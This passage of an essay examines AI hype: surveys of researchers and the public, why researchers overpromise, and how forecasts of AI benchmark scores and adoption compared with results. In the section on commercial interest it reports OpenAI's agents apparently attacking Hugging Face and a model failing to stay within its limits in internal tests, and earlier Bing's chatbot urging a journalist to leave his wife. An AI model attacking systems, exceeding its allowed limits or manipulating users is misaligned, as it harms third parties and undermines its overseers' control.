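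The statement also doesn't specify whose perception it refers to, and rejecting it doesn't show whether that perception overestimates or underestimates AI. Brooks takes the answers to mean that AI is overblown, and most respondents probably meant that. But a researcher who thought the public hadn't noticed recent progress would also have had to reject the statement.

The survey's other well-known figure is that 74% said hype drives the directions of AI research. They were answering the question "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", which presupposes that it is. Another 12% said that theoretical research suffers, and 4% that fewer students are interested in academic research. Brooks adds these shares up to 90%, so respondents seem to have picked one answer each. The 74% would then be the share who thought this answer best described the harm, and a yes-or-no question about whether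 hype drives research might have given a different number.

Respondents liked most of the proposed remedies. They wanted the field to educate the public, including journalists and venture capitalists, about the variety of AI techniques (87%) and to fact-check claims (78%). Another proposal was a public record of AI predictions that someone would regularly check for accuracy. Brooks reports 59% support for it, although the two parts listed (40% who agreed and 29% who strongly agreed) add up to 69%. On either figure, researchers supported this record, which would also expose their own mistakes, less than they supported correcting other people.

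### Hopes, fears and estimates of ability

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put the same questions to AI experts and to the general public in 2024. It found its roughly 1,000 experts through AI conferences, and also surveyed more than 5,000 American adults. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes these results:

| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
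|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |

The first two rows are about whether AI will do good, so they don't show that the experts believe the hype and the public doesn't. Someone can dread a technology because they think it is very powerful. The third row hints that the public may expect AI to become more capable than the experts do, because a system has to be fairly capable before it can replace many workers. But the experts may have expected just as much automation, along with more new jobs.

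The same distinction explains how experts could sound hopeful in Pew's survey and critical in the AAAI's. A researcher can think newspapers exaggerate what chatbots do today and still expect AI to be good for the country by 2044.

Pew's results don't fit the simplest reading of Collins's rule, because the public, though further from the research, was less certain than the experts. Among the public, 43% expected AI to harm them personally and 24% expected it to benefit them. The remaining third gave neither answer, compared with only about a tenth of experts. Perhaps distance makes people more certain only once they have taken an interest in a subject and formed an opinion.

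*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it. This was apparently because they were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities. Differences in how capable people thought AI was did not account for the result. Weizenbaum had hoped to prevent a similar reaction by publishing how ELIZA worked.

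People often use "believing the hype" to cover three attitudes that can vary separately: how capable someone thinks AI is, whether they expect it to do good, and whether they want to use it. A student may happily let a chatbot write her essay, fear that it will take her first job, and have no firm view of what it can do.

### Why researchers overpromise

Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019 for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*. The specialists complained that hype could harm their work by leading people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate a little to persuade investors and win funding.

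A specialist in self-driving vehicles criticised the arrogance of groups that overpromise. He said he would prefer it "if we didn't make wild promises when not necessary", which implies that wild promises are sometimes necessary.

Another interviewee, an AI researcher since the 1980s, defended the field's founders. He thought their famous forecasts were "motivational statements", meant to make people want to join in, and that carefully qualified versions would have motivated nobody. He worried that politicians would mistake the latest forecasts for predictions. But it seems unfair to blame the politicians, since a funder who pays partly because a researcher named a date is entitled to treat that date as a prediction.

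Competition makes the problem worse. One of the older interviewees recalled that in the years around the Lighthill report, rival groups competed for the same money, and the promises in grant proposals grew faster than the field's understanding of how hard its problems were. Suppose two groups apply for one grant, and both privately expect to build a robot that can pick out a cup on a messy table. One promises that, and the other promises a robot that clears the table. If the committee can't tell that the likely results are the same, it will probably prefer the second proposal. The first group then has a reason to promise more next time, so exaggeration can grow even if neither group believes its own claims.

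Funding also influences what researchers study. "Funders follow fashion", said one interviewee, whose own approach was out of fashion with European funders. Another said his AI department merged around 2000 into a larger school, which then concentrated on statistical machine learning and lost some of its variety. These accounts support the 74% figure in the AAAI survey. But the second interviewee also called statistical methods a central pillar of AI's current success, so the school's focus on them, which he regretted, had been a good choice.

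During the televised debate about Lighthill's report in 1973, John McCarthy interrupted to say that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" when he and his colleagues "were trying to get money for a summer study", and the audience laughed. He also had a scientific reason for the name. He and Claude Shannon had earlier asked for papers under the title "automata studies", and he was disappointed that most of the papers they received were about automata rather than machine intelligence.

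Galanos spoke to specialists in one country before ChatGPT existed. *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues, 2025) draws on more recent interviews with 108 machine-learning researchers. It lists dealing with hype as one of three main difficulties in communicating research, along with explaining technical knowledge and the pressure to publish. Some researchers now make videos and post on social media as part of their work. The interviews support the complaint that hype is a burden. They give weaker support to the other half of Galanos's finding, that researchers exaggerate to get money, because the study was about how researchers write and communicate.

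Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, puts more of the blame on researchers, who, for instance, describe a high score on a multiple-choice test as "language understanding" or leave out how uncertain a system's predictions are. Thais also points to private investment in AI, which was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013. Investors who want quick returns reward researchers for exaggerating how fast and original their work is.

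Some of Thais's examples are better than others. Baidu cheated on an image-recognition benchmark and used the result in its marketing, which is clearly misconduct. But Thais also objects that DeepMind's researchers described a Go program as working "without human knowledge" when humans had designed it. The researchers meant that it had learned without any records of human games, which was true and important. A newspaper reader might well misunderstand the phrase, but that is a different fault from making a false claim.

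Critics of AI hype can also understate what AI has achieved. Thais wrote in 2024 that only a handful of prototype self-driving vehicles had been tested on public roads. By then Waymo, Google's sister company, was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities.

Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, compares AI with physics. In September 2015 a detector picked up what looked like the first gravitational wave. Collins was observing the physicists from the inside, and they spent five months looking for every mistake they could reasonably imagine before they held a press conference. He thinks AI should similarly become "its own most severe critic". The field's grander claims, such as that its machines will soon keep people as pets, are in his view aimed at outside audiences and don't rest on any close analysis of what AI has achieved.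 Collins thinks the field no longer needs the hype it relied on when money was short, because its funding is now secure.

More money for AI may not have reduced the incentive to exaggerate, because competition for that money has also grown. The gravitational-wave team had recruited almost every expert in its field, so it could spend five months trying to refute its own results. An AI company that did the same would lose customers to a rival.

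Collins illustrated AI's limits with the sentence "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small". To translate it into French, a machine must work out that "it" is the suitcase, because the French words for trophy and suitcase have different genders. Before the paper came out, a computer scientist told him that programs already solved about 90% of such puzzles. Collins added a footnote saying that this made no difference, because machines still failed at plenty of other problems. He may have been right about those, but if a critic can always replace a solved example with an unsolved one, it is hard to know what would change his mind.

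### Whether hype fades or moves

Galanos argues that hype moves from one social group to another, rather than rising and then falling as Gartner's curve and the idea of AI winters both assume. This can happen because researchers rename old techniques, or because people outside the technical field take up the subject just as those inside it are losing interest.

One interviewee finished a master's in language engineering in 2000 and could choose whether her certificate would read artificial intelligence or informatics. She chose informatics because artificial intelligence "sounded so old fashioned". By the time of the interview, she said, everybody suddenly wanted to do AI, often without knowing what it was.

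Another interviewee said he could find people in almost every industry who were "almost betting on" AI to solve their problems. He thought they would be disillusioned, and joked that they would then move on to quantum computing or nuclear fusion.

Galanos's argument replaces the single bell curve of expectations in the hype-cycle formula with a separate curve for each group. Suppose enthusiasm for an AI product peaks among programmers in its first year, among hospital managers in its third and among government ministers in its fifth. A journalist who talks only to programmers in the third year will report that the hype is over, even though hospitals are just then signing contracts and total enthusiasm may hardly have changed.

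The idea that excitement about AI moves between groups is a useful correction for anyone who judges the mood from one group, and it explains why AI has come back so often. The claim that hype never really fades is much less clear. Nobody has measured every group's enthusiasm over time, and 25 specialists can't speak for ministers or hospital managers. Funding also fell sharply in the 1970s and late 1980s, and some people lost their jobs.

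### How chatbot hype grew

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) studies how enthusiasm for chatbots spread after the release of ChatGPT. Bareis closely read the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures, and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024, then grouped the recurring metaphors and stories under four themes.

Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. An early ChatGPT page carried the line "Ask me anything", and Meta used almost the same words. ChatGPT couldn't look anything up at that time, so the line was bound to mislead people about how far to trust its answers.

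Journalists and users then discovered that chatbots could be disturbing. Kevin Roose of the New York Times published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Bareis points out that alarm drew attention to the technology just as praise did. Even an article about a sinister chatbot presents the technology as powerful.

The press also described the companies' rivalry as a battle. Bareis found that the New York Times used this language more than the chief executives did. One of its headlines described an "arms race". Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper that he sometimes got concerned when people used the word "race". But Microsoft's Satya Nadella, another of the 17, said in early 2023 that he wanted people to know his company had made Google dance.

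The last theme is salvation and catastrophe. In 2023 many well-known figures signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, but Bareis notes that none of the companies paused. Others signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted this statement in a speech that September. Bareis thinks such warnings advertised the technology and distracted from present problems, such as misinformation and the power of a few companies.

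Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, make a related criticism of influential technology commentators. When commentators say that AI will do this or that, they treat it as an agent and hide the people who decide what to build. They also make the future seem to leave little time for democratic decisions. A sentence such as "AI will transform hospitals by 2030" makes the change sound inevitable, although hospital managers and governments could decide otherwise.

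Bareis shows convincingly that companies and journalists reinforced each other's stories, but the study is weaker on motives. Bareis says that hypers "do not care about categories of truth or lie", which one can't learn from their blog posts. The 17 also include people in very different positions. Sam Altman was selling a chatbot, while Yoshua Bengio is a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Bareis closely read 86 articles, chosen by hand from several hundred search results, which can show what stories were available but not how many readers believed them.

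Bareis defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, then treats predictions of very powerful AI as hype. This assumes the predictions are implausible, but insiders disagree about whether they are.

### The disagreement among insiders in 2026

Some of the strongest claims about rapid progress in 2026 came from the heads of AI laboratories. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for the companies to coordinate the pace of development, and Altman agreed. *Pacing the Frontier*, from laboratory employees, had also described a rapid advance in July.

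Other insiders stressed AI's limits. That September, the news site Alliancy quoted Yann LeCun as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence (a system as capable as people across most intellectual work), the newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Amodei was describing how fast systems were getting better at work such as AI research, and LeCun was predicting where one method would stop. A method can improve quickly and still reach a limit. The views do conflict about what to do next, because if LeCun is right, preparing for machines that outperform people at everything is much less urgent.

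The heads of laboratories are among the most confident, which MacKenzie's trough would not have predicted. One explanation is that they are not producers of knowledge in his sense. A chief executive relies on results that other people in the company produce, and so is at the short distance from the research where MacKenzie expects the least doubt. LeCun left Meta and founded a company to develop another approach to AI, so he fits the far side of the trough, where MacKenzie put people committed to a different technology.

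### Commercial interest as a reason for doubt

Critics usually object that the leaders of AI laboratories profit from the belief that their products are extraordinarily powerful. This should count against a claim to the extent that the leaders would be likely to make it even if it were false.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's systems are improving dangerously fast. She thinks the chief executive has a 90% chance of saying so if it is true and an 80% chance if it isn't, because the claim attracts money either way. By Bayes' rule, hearing him say it should raise her estimate only to 53%. Now suppose the company instead stops training a valuable model. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of that when the danger is real and a 5% chance when it isn't, the pause should raise her estimate from 50% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why an action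 that costs a company money can be better evidence than what its executives say in interviews.

OpenAI took some steps of this kind in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after finding that its own agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The company's *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests. These decisions weaken an argument sceptics could make in 2023, that the people warning of catastrophe hadn't stopped anything.

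It hasn't disappeared, because the pauses may have been a smaller sacrifice than they seem. Two weeks is a short time, and OpenAI had legal and political reasons to look careful after its agents had attacked another company. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had relaxed its own safety policy to avoid slowing development. The new version dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. An investor who counts OpenAI's pauses as evidence of sincerity should also count Anthropic's decision as evidence against it.

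OpenAI paused because it couldn't keep its agents under control, which makes it hard to dismiss the company's warnings as pure marketing. Breaking into another company's computers also takes skill. But a system can be hard to control without being close to human ability in general, so the pauses are weak evidence about whether LeCun is right.

Sceptics also have interests. LeCun's company will find it easier to raise money if investors think language models are a dead end, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising them. If commercial interest were enough to dismiss a claim, we would have to dismiss theirs too. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are probably the most informative, such as Altman's complaint about the hype around GPT-3, or the admission by several of Galanos's interviewees that they exaggerate to get funding.

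## Forecasts checked against what happened

A speaker's motives are hard to judge, but anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed. Insiders are best known for forecasts that came true decades late or haven't come true yet. Since 2021, when researchers began collecting and grading forecasts of AI test scores, those forecasts have more often been too low than too high.

### Chess, radiologists and robotaxis

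Herbert Simon gave a talk in 1957 that he published the next year with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They based these predictions on recent programs and the pace of research. One program already played a fair game of checkers, and several others could play rudimentary chess.

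No computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, 29 years after the deadline. It is harder to say when the theorem prediction came true, because Simon and Newell didn't define "important". In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem about sixty years old. By a stricter standard, the date could be as late as 2026, when *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reported that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with machine-checked proofs or counterexamples.

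*ComputerChess History*, written when Kasparov could still beat the machines, attributes the chess error to early optimists who grossly underestimated how complex human thinking is and how hard it is to model. That is only part of the explanation, because Deep Blue later won by examining about 200 million positions a second, without modelling human thinking very closely. This approach got around the problem Simon and Newell were working on, but it had to wait for faster hardware.

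In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected neural networks to read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Five years later hospitals were still hiring and training radiologists. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about reading images and that he got the timing wrong. His advice was worse than his forecast, because radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and discuss cases with other doctors. Software could therefore overtake them at reading images without making them unnecessary.

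Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in April 2019 that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2020 it had none. Tesla began a small paid service in Texas in 2025, with an employee in each car. A version of what Musk described did exist by his deadline, because another company, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix metropolitan area in October 2020.

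All three forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so they can't show how often insiders expect too much.

### Experts and others on human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 published predictions of when a machine would match human thinking, the earliest from the 1950s. They reduced each to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range, and classed 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert. Gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common, and the non-expert predictions varied in much the same way. The machine was 16 to 25 years away in 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve the predictions.

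Their proposed explanation draws on research into expert judgement, which suggests that experts do best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A manager who estimates how long software projects will take gets this kind of practice, but someone predicting when the first machine of its kind will be built does not.

Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the public data had a column for how each person reached their prediction, but none for whether the person was an expert. In that column, 62 entries read "expert authority", which matches the number of supposed experts. That label seems to have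 covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who used a mathematical model would have counted as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks and four other people appeared in both groups.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' line of work. In this table, artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers are people who work specifically on human-level AI.

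| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years away | Over 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In the sparse data available, AGI researchers expected human-level AI much sooner than other AI researchers did. This may be because they knew more about the subject, or because people who think a goal is close are more likely to work on it.

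An earlier predicted date isn't necessarily a better one. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so the only predictions that could be marked wrong by then were those that had been too early. A philosopher who predicted in 1970 that it would take until 2150 could not have been counted as wrong, even if human-level AI arrives in 2030. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that when predictions differ by about a century, many of them must be inaccurate, but the whole set may still be informative. So the correction removed the evidence that experts were no better than anyone else, but it gave no evidence that they were better.

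### Steinhardt's contests

Forecasts of test scores a year ahead are much easier to grade. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, gave a probability for each range of scores as well as a best guess.

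The hardest benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests. The best system scored 6.9% when the forecasting contest opened. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, they expected 57.1% and the best system scored 68%. The forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. They also somewhat underestimated progress on recognising actions in videos, but overestimated it on a test that uses images altered to fool the system.

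The accuracy of the MATH forecast depended heavily on luck. Google's Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the very date the forecast was for. If Minerva had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Even then, the forecasters would have deserved little credit, because they expected slow improvement when the field was about to make a leap. When scores move in leaps, grading a forecast on a single date can be very misleading.

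Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless. Hypermind's software had limited how much uncertainty they could express. He had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

He thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. The Hypermind forecasters had expected faster progress on MATH than he had, and he believed he had expected more than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was too far beyond what AI could do. But these researchers had not written down any probabilities, so he was guessing their views from conversation.

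The next round made Steinhardt more optimistic about experts. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both well inside the ranges he had published a year earlier. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he judged that his reasoning had mostly held up too, although he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their middle estimate was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods could already have achieved 74.2% when they made it.

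Steinhardt suggests two reasons why experts looked better the second time. Experts who volunteer formal forecasts may be more likely to be right than their colleagues. People also think harder about a number they have to publish than about a casual remark. Hinton's advice on radiologists was closer to a casual remark, so it may be poor evidence of what careful insiders would have predicted.

### AI specialists against superforecasters

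In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or climate, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

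| Achievement | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One common grade for a forecast is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

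where p is the probability someone gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If each row of the table counts as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters average 0.82 and the specialists 0.58. Someone who had said 50% every time would have got 0.25. That person would have done badly on the rest of the tournament, though, because many of the other questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

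The specialists were clearly less wrong about AI, but the reason is uncertain. They may have understood AI better, or, as Steinhardt notes, they may just have heard in time about Minerva, which came out around when the first forecasts were due. Specialists also expected more change than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, and the real amount was 0.01 million. If specialists tend to expect too much of their own technologies, the AI specialists may have done better because AI happened to advance quickly.

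The four AI outcomes aren't independent tests either, because someone who underestimated how much increasing model size would improve reasoning would probably have got all four wrong.

Across all short-run questions, superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own subjects were almost equally accurate. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the third percentile. But neither the specialists nor the superforecasters beat a formula that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the formula either.

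The institute now also runs a regular panel of AI experts. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a problem set from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts varied within both the expert and superforecaster groups, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

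A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five, while the earlier leading models had solved one each and three between them. With so few problems, the best score depends partly on luck. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem has about a 5% chance of solving five or more. Among ten such models with independent results, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 40%. The experts were probably too cautious, since a model reached their 2030 figure almost five years early, but the gap between 33% and 14% makes their error look more certain than it is.

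### A fast forecast that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, made the opposite mistake. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027, with many measurable predictions along the way. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first of these in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*. They compared the actual pace of progress on each quantity with the predicted pace, and estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

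The result depends on how they average. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they care more about what AI systems can do than about how many chips companies own. That is a judgement call, but not a self-serving one, since it gave them the lower grade.

The scenario's final year begins about 20 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 20 months would take about 31, and the final year's events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow, which would move the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

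Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace. As predicted, agents that book trips or order food appeared but struggled to attract users. But the scenario gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months, and they think the real leaders were at most two months apart. Descriptions are easier to grade generously than numbers, and Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading descriptions they had written themselves.

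One of the misses shows how a small difference in conditions can change a forecast's grade. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* counts Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82% that September as remarkably close. Epoch AI puts the best score at the end of the year at 80.9%. The faulty problems that OpenAI's audit found may also explain part of the shortfall.

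### Scores too low, practice too early?

These results suggest that experts may underestimate benchmark scores and expect everyday practice to change sooner than it does. The best-known cases fit this pattern, since the MATH score arrived years earlier than forecast and radiologists kept their jobs. Some of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts for the next five years fit it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, but AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022 rather than in 2025, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected didn't happen.

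The best-known cases aren't a fair test of this idea, because most of the overestimates come from prominent people addressing an audience and most of the underestimates from groups who wrote down probabilities, sometimes for money. A fairer test would ask the same people about both scores and practice. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, did this in a survey at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers with what happened. Of the 421 forecasters, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. The group was unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

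| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
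| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters got two of the five scores almost exactly right, two too low and one too high. Beyond the scores, they overestimated how much the public would worry and expected AI companies to earn only about half of what they did. The survey's outdated starting figure for revenue explains a little of that underestimate. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and even the tripling that the more optimistic forecasters expected would have brought revenue to only $19 billion.

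*AI 2027* fits the pattern even less well. It predicted faster AI progress than occurred, yet one of its authors wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue had exceeded the scenario's forecast. Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much AI is used in practice, since a firm can pay for subscriptions that its staff hardly use. Still, it would be odd for customers to increase their spending nearly fivefold in a year on something that changed nothing.

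Many people also expect higher test scores than AI systems achieve. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one social-media user's forecast that a system would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score it lists is 37.2%.

The type of task may explain the forecasting errors at least as well as the difference between scores and practice. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted when machines would reach various milestones. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, reports that progress was then faster than they predicted in language and programming, and slower in games and robotics. MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad belong with language, and Musk's robotaxis with robotics. Go is an exception among the games, although AlphaGo surprised experts less than people later claimed.

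Forecasters have also underestimated how much money would go into AI. Planned Obsolescence notes that both groups in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. GPT-4, which came out a few months after they finished, reportedly cost more than $100 million. Someone who assumes spending will barely grow for eight years will probably expect too little from the models as well. Low spending forecasts can't account for Minerva, which appeared within a year of the first MATH forecasts, but they may explain some of the longer-range errors.

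The proposed pattern fits the contests of 2021 and 2022 reasonably well, along with a few famous remarks. It fails when the same people forecast both scores and effects. Correcting experts' forecasts by raising every score and delaying every effect would have made the 2025 revenue forecast less accurate.

### Who gets graded

The record of graded forecasts leaves out most of what insiders believed. People remember Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast, but nobody has a list of the colleagues who privately expected fifty years. Some of the best-informed insiders also stay out of forecasting contests, and others skip questions. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament commented under Steinhardt's second post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public. This was honourable, but it means that a contest may test insiders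 without their main advantage.

Many predictions are also hard to grade. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of its eight major predictions as on track and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four were still open or too early to grade. Such a score depends heavily on how the grader defines "on track".

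A fair comparison of insiders with outsiders would ask both groups the same questions on the same day and give them the same facts about current scores. Everyone would answer in probabilities, and someone other than the forecasters would publish and grade all the answers. The questions would allow errors in both directions and cover enough separate subjects that one surprise couldn't decide the outcome. It would also compare both groups' forecasts with a simple extension of the trend. The 2022 tournament came close to this, but its superforecasters are hardly typical outsiders. Its sample of the educated public was closer to typical, but the published result for that group combines all subjects, so it doesn't show whether they expected too much or too little of AI.

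A single forecast, even a well-defined one, gives limited evidence of how reliable the forecaster is. Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, also written by an insider, made that claim precise enough to check and gave it about a 6% chance. Anthropic's prediction has no single probability attached, so this example uses a hypothetical rival forecaster who says 60%, and a reader who at first trusts the rival and the sceptic equally. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, the reader should become about 70% confident that the sceptic is the better guide, and no more than that, because the rival also gave this outcome a 40% chance. If it does arrive, the reader should be about 91% confident that the rival is the better guide.

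## Evidence from real work

Software developers were among the first to use AI heavily in paid work, and their tools record most of what they do. Much of the best evidence on how AI performs in ordinary jobs therefore comes from programming, including the programming AI companies do to build their next models.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

In early 2025 METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do work they would have done anyway. All of them contributed regularly to large open-source projects. On average, they had five years' experience on their project, and it had over a million lines of code.

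In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided, job by job, whether the developer could use AI. The 16 developers completed 246 jobs of about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because they defined each job before the draw, nobody could seem more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one job into three.

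The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered to pay them more for better predictions.

| Source | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A job that would normally take an hour took developers about 71 minutes when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they thought it had taken 48. Their estimate of how much time AI saved had changed by only four percentage points after many hours of using it.

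A developer who finishes a job in 71 minutes with AI never finds out that it would have taken 60 without it, whereas the people answering trivia questions saw their real scores after each set. Some participants also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for less time. The developers weren't bad judges of their work in general, since their forecasts of how long each job would take correlated fairly well with the real times (about 0.6, where 1 is perfect).

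Participants who were allowed to use the AI did not have to use it. Someone who used it only where it saved time would not have been slower on average. So participants must often have used it where it slowed them down, either because they misjudged when it would help or because they preferred the easier way of working.

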